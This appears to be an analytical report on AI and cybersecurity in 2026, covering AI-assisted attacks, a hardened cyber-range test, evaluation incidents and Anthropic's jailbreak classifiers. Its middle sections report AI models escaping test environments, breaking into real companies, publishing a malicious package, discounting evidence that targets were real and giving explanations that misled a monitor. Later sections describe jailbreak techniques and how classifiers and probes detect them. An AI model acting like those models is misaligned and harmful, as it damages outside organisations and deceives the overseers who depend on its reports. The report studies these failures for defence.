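
Official statements about the number of AI-assisted attacks changed quickly. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months, although experts still had not seen exploitation grow in step with the discovery of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

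The statements may be compatible, because incident reports arrive late and AI-assisted attacks can increase before the total number of attacks does. However, Martin's article gives no figure for the "marked" increase, and investigators who have just learned to recognise a tool will find it more often. AI-assisted attacks have probably increased, but the size of the increase is unknown.

The NCSC blames frameworks that developers built for authorised testing, used with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The most prominent of these frameworks in November was Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

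According to the NCSC, the frameworks exploit known kinds of weakness with tools that a typical attacker already had. The frameworks add speed, persistence and low cost. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This fits Anthropic's finding that well-funded attackers used to differ from the rest more in labour than in secret knowledge.

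The agency observes that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the frameworks are noisy, so a target that monitors its own network can detect them easily, at least until somebody designs a quieter one. Unlike the model provider, the target also knows whether it hired anyone to test its systems. Its monitoring works whichever model the attacker uses, including an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching.

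### What a current agent can do without safeguards

All the cyber misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found none involving its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which may be because their safeguards are stronger or because it has not caught the attackers using them. Documented misuse is therefore weak evidence of what attackers could do with the best current models. A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 provides better evidence.

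The test network, called Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and security software on the machines. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

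Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login to the company's systems. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research section, and it received no further instructions or help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
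| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. According to AISI, the best model in April, Claude Mythos Preview, had finished a smaller, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts.

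AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Several other conditions also made the task easier:

- Nobody was defending the network. The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to alarms. If current agents are as noisy as the NCSC reports, this matters a great deal.
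- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test therefore shows that they could take over a hardened network from a better starting position than AISI intended.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the updates from September 2026 onwards.

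The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or old forgotten systems. Some of these differences may have made the test easier than a real attack, but the lack of old systems may have made it harder, since they often give an attacker an easy way in. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise recommends adding active defenders to such tests to show whether an agent can avoid detection as well as get in.

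Even with these conditions, the result is strong evidence of capability. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability includes carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI found that its results support that rating for both Astra models. The results don't show how much a criminal could get from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on, or how much the model would help a skilled human attacker, which AISI did not measure.

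Safeguards at the provider also protect only for a limited time. According to The Decoder, another AISI study found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on the network that Mythos Preview finished in April. A test run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If the same lag held for Zero Energy, an open-weight model could solve it by about mid-2027. AISI cautions that its study does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in capability.

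## Intrusions and leaks with no attacker

Tests such as Zero Energy are safe only if the model cannot reach real systems from inside them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations too. Nobody had told the models to attack these organisations, and no outsider had planted instructions for them.

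### An exercise connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three cases. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and judged the models more harshly.

All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed until July. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. As in the Zero Energy test, the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

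| Model | What led it outside | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
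| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring company's system and installed a remote-control script | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Gained administrator access, collected credentials and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |

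Three of the four models looked elsewhere after getting stuck. The Opus 4.6 version tried to give up eight times, but an error in Anthropic's test software had disabled the command for doing so.

Anthropic found six of these seven runs among the roughly 141,000 it searched first, and the seventh, by Opus 4.6, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. But most of Anthropic's cyber tests have no internet connection, so the count is a poor guide to how models behave online. AISI saw a much higher rate in a test where it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

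Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported the Meta incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported the Google incident in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### How the models discounted the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 of its 1,881 actions. It then spent most of the session trying to open an account at PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which included looking for a phone number to register with and cryptocurrency to pay for one. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections and because the system date was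 in 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. When 15 outside systems installed the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Mythos 5 was able to recognise the evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgement for only 1% of actions. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to say whether the results were real, while the model in the run could ignore the question and did so for 27% of actions. But for the remaining 72% it called the results simulated, so most of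 the gap is a difference in judgement.

Anthropic also replayed the run with stronger evidence that the target was real. This made the model more likely to write, just before committing to its plan, that the target might be real (from about 11% of replays to 88%). But it carried on in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the real PyPI, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. The model apparently treated the lack of proof that the target was real as permission to continue.

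Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered every time that nobody had. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

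The internal research model tested at length whether its environment was real before concluding that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Much later it recognised a company's name and stopped, which the July report described as a hopeful sign about newer models. In replays from that moment, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its stopping may have been luck.

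### Why Anthropic called it misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, it withdrew that assessment and admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Anthropic now identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

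The revised view is better supported. The false statement in the prompt was a reason to suspect a simulation, but it does not explain why strong evidence barely affected what Mythos 5 did, or the behavior of Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence of the intrusions, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the flag. These findings do not establish that Mythos 5 was honest. It gave contradictory answers about possible harm, which it acknowledged in 27% of answers it was told would stay private and 13% of other answers. Tools that read the model's internal states gave weak evidence of doubts it never wrote down. The record of its actions was complete, but its explanations of them were unreliable and misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about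 50% without it.

Training probably contributed to the incident. Anthropic had omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure from Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls the omission a mistake. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the comparison between models is more useful than the rates themselves.

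All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own products. The company has agreed to give METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

### Leaks during ordinary work

Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model to attack anything. But coding agents often work around obstacles. Anthropic gave models simulated programming and data-engineering tasks that they could not finish inside their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to escape the sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

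*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article from November, describes a leak that also began with an obstacle. A coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables. These are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and they often include passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant exposed live production passwords and access tokens for personnel systems. The article is tagged with NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses, and its product AI Scout, so the research probably comes from that vendor. The article gives prominence to the assistant's own confession, but a model's account of its behaviour needs checking against logs, as Mythos 5's answers showed. A single case also does not show how common such leaks are.

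Kevin Roleke tested the problem more systematically by planting realistic secrets in six software projects and recording every message that Codex and Claude Code sent to their providers. When he asked the agents to look around a project and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. Sending secrets to the model's provider is less serious than making them public, but the owner still no longer controls every copy.

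Other secrets do become public. Claude Code asks permission before running a new command. If the developer chooses "allow always", it saves the exact command in a hidden file in the project folder, as TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* explains. If the command contains a password, publishing the folder exposes it. The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). It found another 1,160 in related places, such as saved chats with agents.

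### PixelLeak

The largest count comes from *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026 by Glow, a company that sells security for employees' computers. It reports more than 13,000 internal images on public pages of GitHub, the main site where programmers store and review code. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI company and several of the Fortune 500.

In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to change how a program looked and to attach screenshots for colleagues to review. GitHub's official way of attaching images works only in a web browser. The agents were using a command line, so they put the images in a public repository, where the reviewers and anyone else could see them. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the screenshots included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen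 agents turned the workaround into a reusable routine within a week and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings.

Glow reproduced the leak with Claude Code and Opus 5, using a private project for a Minesweeper game. The agent reasoned that reviewers had to see the images and that the project could contain only one file, so it created a public repository to satisfy both conditions. It met every stated requirement, but these did not include confidentiality, which most employees would have taken for granted.

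The reproduction makes Glow's explanation convincing, but it does not show that agents posted all 13,000 images. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, and a person can run it as easily as an agent can. Glow also has a product to sell, but the images are easier to verify than most vendors' claims because they were on public pages and Glow began notifying their owners on 9 September.

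### Nothing for an input filter to find

The classifier that failed against EchoLeak had a hostile email to detect. In PixelLeak, the agent read an honest request, an accurate description of GitHub's limits and the company's own files. None of this input was harmful, so a classifier would have had nothing to detect and any alarm would have been false. Anthropic found that its cyber classifiers would have stopped three of the test intrusions almost immediately, but they would have been reacting to the prompt's description of an attack exercise, so they would also have stopped a properly sealed exercise.

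Meta's Rule of Two does not help either. The agent in Glow's reproduction had private data and a way to publish it but read nothing from strangers, so the rule would let it work unsupervised.

Later checks can also miss the leak. Glow warns that scanners for leaked secrets read text but not images. In 93% of its cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under a personal username, outside the company account that a security team would normally watch.

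### Limiting what a mistaken agent can do

US government agencies define an insider threat by a person's access, not their intent, and *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) applies that definition to agents. Under it, an operator can cut Mythos 5's network connection without first settling what the model believed. McDaniel writes for GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, but the argument doesn't depend on the product.

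Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules that Anthropic now follows and asks outside testers to follow. By default, the test environment can connect only to the model, and testers confirm this before each evaluation. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and they make sure the exercise has a solution. Prompts must say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the environment is set up wrongly. A monitor ends any run that goes out of bounds.

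A sealed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's intrusions, though OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed network. Instructions are less reliable. In replays, a reminder about the limits of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

Narrower permissions would have been more useful against PixelLeak than a list of approved websites. The list would not have stopped it, because the public copies were on GitHub, which the agents needed for their work. An agent whose access token lets it write only to one private repository cannot create a public one in an employee's name.

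The same goes for reading. An assistant that reviews code rarely needs production passwords, and if they are not on the machine, the assistant cannot find them while looking for a missing file. When an agent must use a protected service, a credential proxy can hold the password and add it to the agent's requests, so that the password never enters the context. Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax discusses such proxies in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, an interview with Zorz (2026).

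Short-lived credentials reduce the harm from secrets that leak anyway. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, cites a Verizon report in which the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository was 94 days. A password that expires after an hour would be useless to an attacker for nearly all of that time. However, an automated attacker may need only minutes, and expiring credentials do not protect other leaked data, such as a screenshot of a customer's bill.

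Review before publication would have caught both the screenshots and Mythos 5's package. Publishing is rare enough for a person to approve each new public repository or package. Automated checks on tool calls can help with an agent's other commands, which a person could hardly approve one by one. The reviewer has to check the destination as well as the content. In the PixelLeak cases, colleagues were supposed to examine the screenshots, but apparently few noticed that the images were on a public page.

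## Anthropic's classifiers for detecting jailbreaks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that score the text going into and out of Claude and block an exchange when the score is too high. A user who wants help with chemical or biological weapons has to get the model to write out the dangerous information, which gives the classifiers a chance to stop it. In the PixelLeak cases, by contrast, an input filter had nothing to detect, because neither the request nor the company's files were harmful.

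Anthropic's classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that making a weapon takes many steps, and that somebody without training cannot tell a correct instruction from a wrong one, so they need reliable answers at every step. Suppose a jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing a detailed answer to each of ten questions, independently. It then answers all ten only 0.6% of the time, which is why Anthropic counts how many questions an attack answers. The real protection is weaker than this figure suggests, since attackers can combine several jailbreaks and may manage with partial answers.

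### From written rules to training data

The method starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Software creates variants by translating these examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless queries written by contractors and trains a language model to tell harmful content from harmless content.

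The permitted categories teach the classifier not to refuse a request based on its topic alone. This matters because discussions of high-school chemistry and of buying restricted chemicals share much of their vocabulary.

The finished classifier runs without access to the rules, unlike monitors that check each conversation directly against written rules. To change what it blocks, Anthropic edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains it.

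The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's input before Claude answered, and the other read Claude's answer as it appeared, estimating after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the software cut the answer off. This design avoids the weakness in SearchLeak, where a safeguard took effect only after the browser had begun to display the answer. It still depends on the surrounding software working correctly. During testing, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one attack seem to defeat the system completely.

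### What the 2025 tests covered

The 2025 results come from two versions of the system, and it is easy to credit one version with the other's results.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its classifiers in a bounty programme, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to produce detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable in a product.

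A second version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, refused far less often. Anthropic tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The researchers had first removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86% is not a typical success rate for jailbreaks. Running the model with the second version took 23.7% more compute. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

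Automated attacks are a weaker test than attacks by people who adapt, so Anthropic then opened a model guarded by the classifiers to the public for a week in February 2025. After five days without a successful attack, four participants got through all eight questions in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to it. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real product, because the classifiers stayed unchanged all week and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker could find that out only by trying the instructions. Even so, 339 serious participants needed only about 3,700 hours in total to break a system that had blocked over 95% of automated attacks.

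### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the January 2026 version of the classifiers. When the researchers looked for what the earlier design missed, they found that checking input and output separately was a weakness. An attacker could scatter a question through a long input so that no part of it looked harmful, or have the model answer in coded terms that only made sense to someone who had read the question. Neither classifier had both the question and the answer. The EchoLeak filters failed for a similar reason, because none of them had access to both the stranger's email and the data leaving the company.

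Two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other, so an answer obtained this way is more likely to be wrong. The gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find another attack that reduces accuracy even less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the user's input and rescores the conversation as the model writes its answer. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when the researchers also gave it the answer. But it was a larger model than the old output classifier, so monitoring took 50% more compute.

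### Escalating the suspicious cases

To reduce computation, the researchers added a first classifier that uses less compute. It scores every exchange and passes only those it flags to the second, more compute-intensive classifier. A false alarm from the first classifier uses some computing time but does not annoy the user, so this classifier can flag generously.

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the pair takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Newer models and better engineering contributed more to the savings than the cascade did. Together, all these changes cut the compute needed for monitoring by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, and the updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for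 a factor of three.

Adding a weaker classifier as a first stage can even improve accuracy. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, the forerunner of the January paper, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a two-stage cascade sometimes outperformed its second stage alone. The two classifiers made different mistakes, so a lenient first stage cleared many harmless exchanges that the second would have blocked, and few harmful ones. They warned that this might not hold against an adaptive attacker, who could avoid the second stage by finding a way to get a low score from the first.

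### A probe inside the model

Since the first stage runs on everything, it dominates the bill. The January system replaces it with a linear activation probe, which uses numbers that Claude computes anyway. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe joins the lists from all layers into one, aₜ for the token at position t, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds everything up:

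zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sum zₜ, called a logit, can be any number, and the function σ converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −4 about 2%. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

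The probe is difficult to train because each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, but in use the probe must classify the exchange at every token. A classification is needed at every token because a single alarm is enough to interrupt the answer.

An answer may run to thousands of tokens, so one freak score could interrupt a harmless one. The researchers therefore average the logits over the last 16 tokens:

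sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens in a window have a logit of −4 and one has +8. The +8 token alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives about 4%, so the text isn't flagged. A harmful passage keeps producing high logits, so its average rises too. In tests, much longer windows worked less well, as did no averaging. Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It mixes each new logit with the previous average, so the software has to store only one number.

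Averaging does nothing about the labels. Imagine two conversations that open with the same chemistry lesson, after which one turns to nerve agents and the other to homework. The same opening now appears once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless". Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout a lesson that is plainly innocent. The researchers' solution is to weight each position by the probe's own score:

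L = Σₜ gₜ · ℓ(y, σ(sₜ))

gₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ/τ)

L is the loss, which training tries to minimize. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, −ln p if y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if y is 0. The weights gₜ add up to 1, and the exponential concentrates them almost entirely on the positions with the highest scores. The temperature τ controls how concentrated they are, and at a very high temperature all positions count equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

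A harmful exchange with four positions, invented for illustration, shows the effect.

| Position | Content | Smoothed logit | Penalty ℓ | Weight g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | −4 | 4.02 | 0.1% |
| 2 | Harmless | −4 | 4.02 | 0.1% |
| 3 | Harmless | −3 | 3.05 | 0.2% |
| 4 | Harmful | 3 | 0.05 | 99.6% |

The probe has scored every position correctly, but with equal weights its loss would still be 2.78, nearly all of it from low scores on harmless text. With the softmax weights the loss is 0.06, and training barely changes the scores at the first three positions. If a harmless exchange also scored 3 at its last position, that position would again carry nearly all the weight, and the loss would be about 3. A single confident false alarm therefore adds a large loss in training, which suits a system where one alarm stops the answer.

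Training for the 2025 output classifier dealt with the same mismatch by gradually shifting from each token's own score to the highest score so far. In the researchers' comparison, the smoothed and weighted version did better, and removing either feature made the probe worse.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the best probe let roughly 1.4% succeed. It nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a full language model, but flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because the attackers weren't trying to evade the probe.

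### The combined score

In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange, and about 5.5% go on to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. For those, the software combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the external classifier make different errors. The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier −4, the combined value is −0.15, so a moderately high probe score can't block an exchange when the classifier's score is strongly negative. The exact weights matter little, since equal weighting was close to the best in tests.

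The probe in the cascade uses almost no computation, so the computation needed falls from 43% to about 5.5% of what running the second classifier on everything would take, roughly an eightfold reduction. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% extra computation for Claude Opus 4. The 23.7% figure from 2025 was relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two percentages have different baselines.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

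Cunningham and colleagues ran bounty programmes on four systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The 95% intervals in the table are this report's own calculations from their counts.

| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Vulnerabilities / queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
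|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The compute savings are large and certain. The last system also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one event. Counts of rare events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing k events when λ are expected is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one event if the expected number were 5.57, and the same chance of seeing at least one if it were 0.025. A single event is therefore compatible with any expected number between these two, which differ by a factor of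 more than 200.

The interval for the newest system contains the rate measured for the oldest. At that older rate, attackers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs combined provide stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in their favour about 4% of the time. Judging the question and answer together therefore probably helps, but these counts give little support to the claim that the probe added further protection.

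Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat queries as independent, when in reality one person refines one idea over hundreds of queries. Time spent is a useful second measure, though the numbers are small here too. Against the separate classifiers, attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after 27 hours on average. Against the exchange classifier, they found one such jailbreak, after 100 hours. They found none in about 1,700 hours on the final system, only a single lesser vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

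The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and their marking schemes for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000 while paying less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material should make vulnerabilities easier to find, but the lower pay may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes. The systems also guarded three different Claude models, though the researchers expect this to matter little.

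The bounty programme for the two-stage cascade produced five findings, but none revealed a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on every question. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### How many refusals are correct?

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That baseline is the 2025 figure of 0.38%, which is a different measure, the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations when a chemical-weapons classifier was used. In the 2026 comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

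A rate of 0.05% is small, but harmful requests are rarer still. Suppose that ten of every million exchanges are real attempts to get weapons information. The ten is an assumption, since nobody outside Anthropic knows the true number.

| Stage | Exchanges | Harmful among them, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Sent on by the probe (5.5%) | 55,000 | 10 |
| Refused (0.05%) | 500 | 10 |

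Even if the system catches all ten harmful exchanges, 490 of the 500 refusals are mistakes, so at most 2% are correct. At 50% recall, 1% are correct. For half of the refusals to be correct, at least 250 exchanges in a million would have to be harmful. The second stage is needed because refusing everything the probe flags would block about 55,000 exchanges to stop ten harmful ones (see the table).

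This doesn't make the system a bad one, since a mistaken refusal only briefly irritates an ordinary user, and 999,500 of the million exchanges go through. But a refusal alone is very poor grounds for closing an account or reporting someone to the police. Repeated refusals are better evidence, but a virologist, like the hired security tester, is likely to trigger the classifier again and again, much as an attacker would.

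The refusal rate on real traffic also does not measure recall, because it would hardly change if the classifiers missed all ten harmful exchanges. Only tests with known attacks can measure what gets through, and those tests go out of date.

### Attacks that change over time

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

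Retraining solves this, but paying people to label new examples every week is expensive. The researchers instead had the detector label each week's new prompts, then retrained it on all the data so far, treating its labels as correct. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, as good a result as retraining on human labels. It worked because the popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so the previous week's detector still recognised most of the new attacks. The detector also needed a full month of human labels to start with, because after only one week it could not reach the 0.1% false positive rate.

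The data make the task easier than it would be for Anthropic. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 templates on a public website, combined with different harmful questions. Jailbreaks also make up about 17% of the collection. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly label only about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks, compared with thousands of correct labels. If only ten in a million exchanges were harmful, it would wrongly label about 1,000 per million, and it would be retrained mostly on its own mistakes. In the ordinary chats they collected, Piet and colleagues found 54 hidden jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts. Even at that rate, which is far higher than ten in a million, about a quarter of the detector's jailbreak labels would be wrong.

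Self-training also fails against new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from its training data, assuming that the attackers did not know about the detector. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

They built a second tool for such cases. When a model gives a harmful answer, the tool separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and tries it with ten other forbidden questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the tool reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% of one new kind of jailbreak and 79% of the other, because it tests what a prompt does regardless of how it looks. It can act only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking them.

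### The classifiers in Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic's product decisions now depend heavily on these safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

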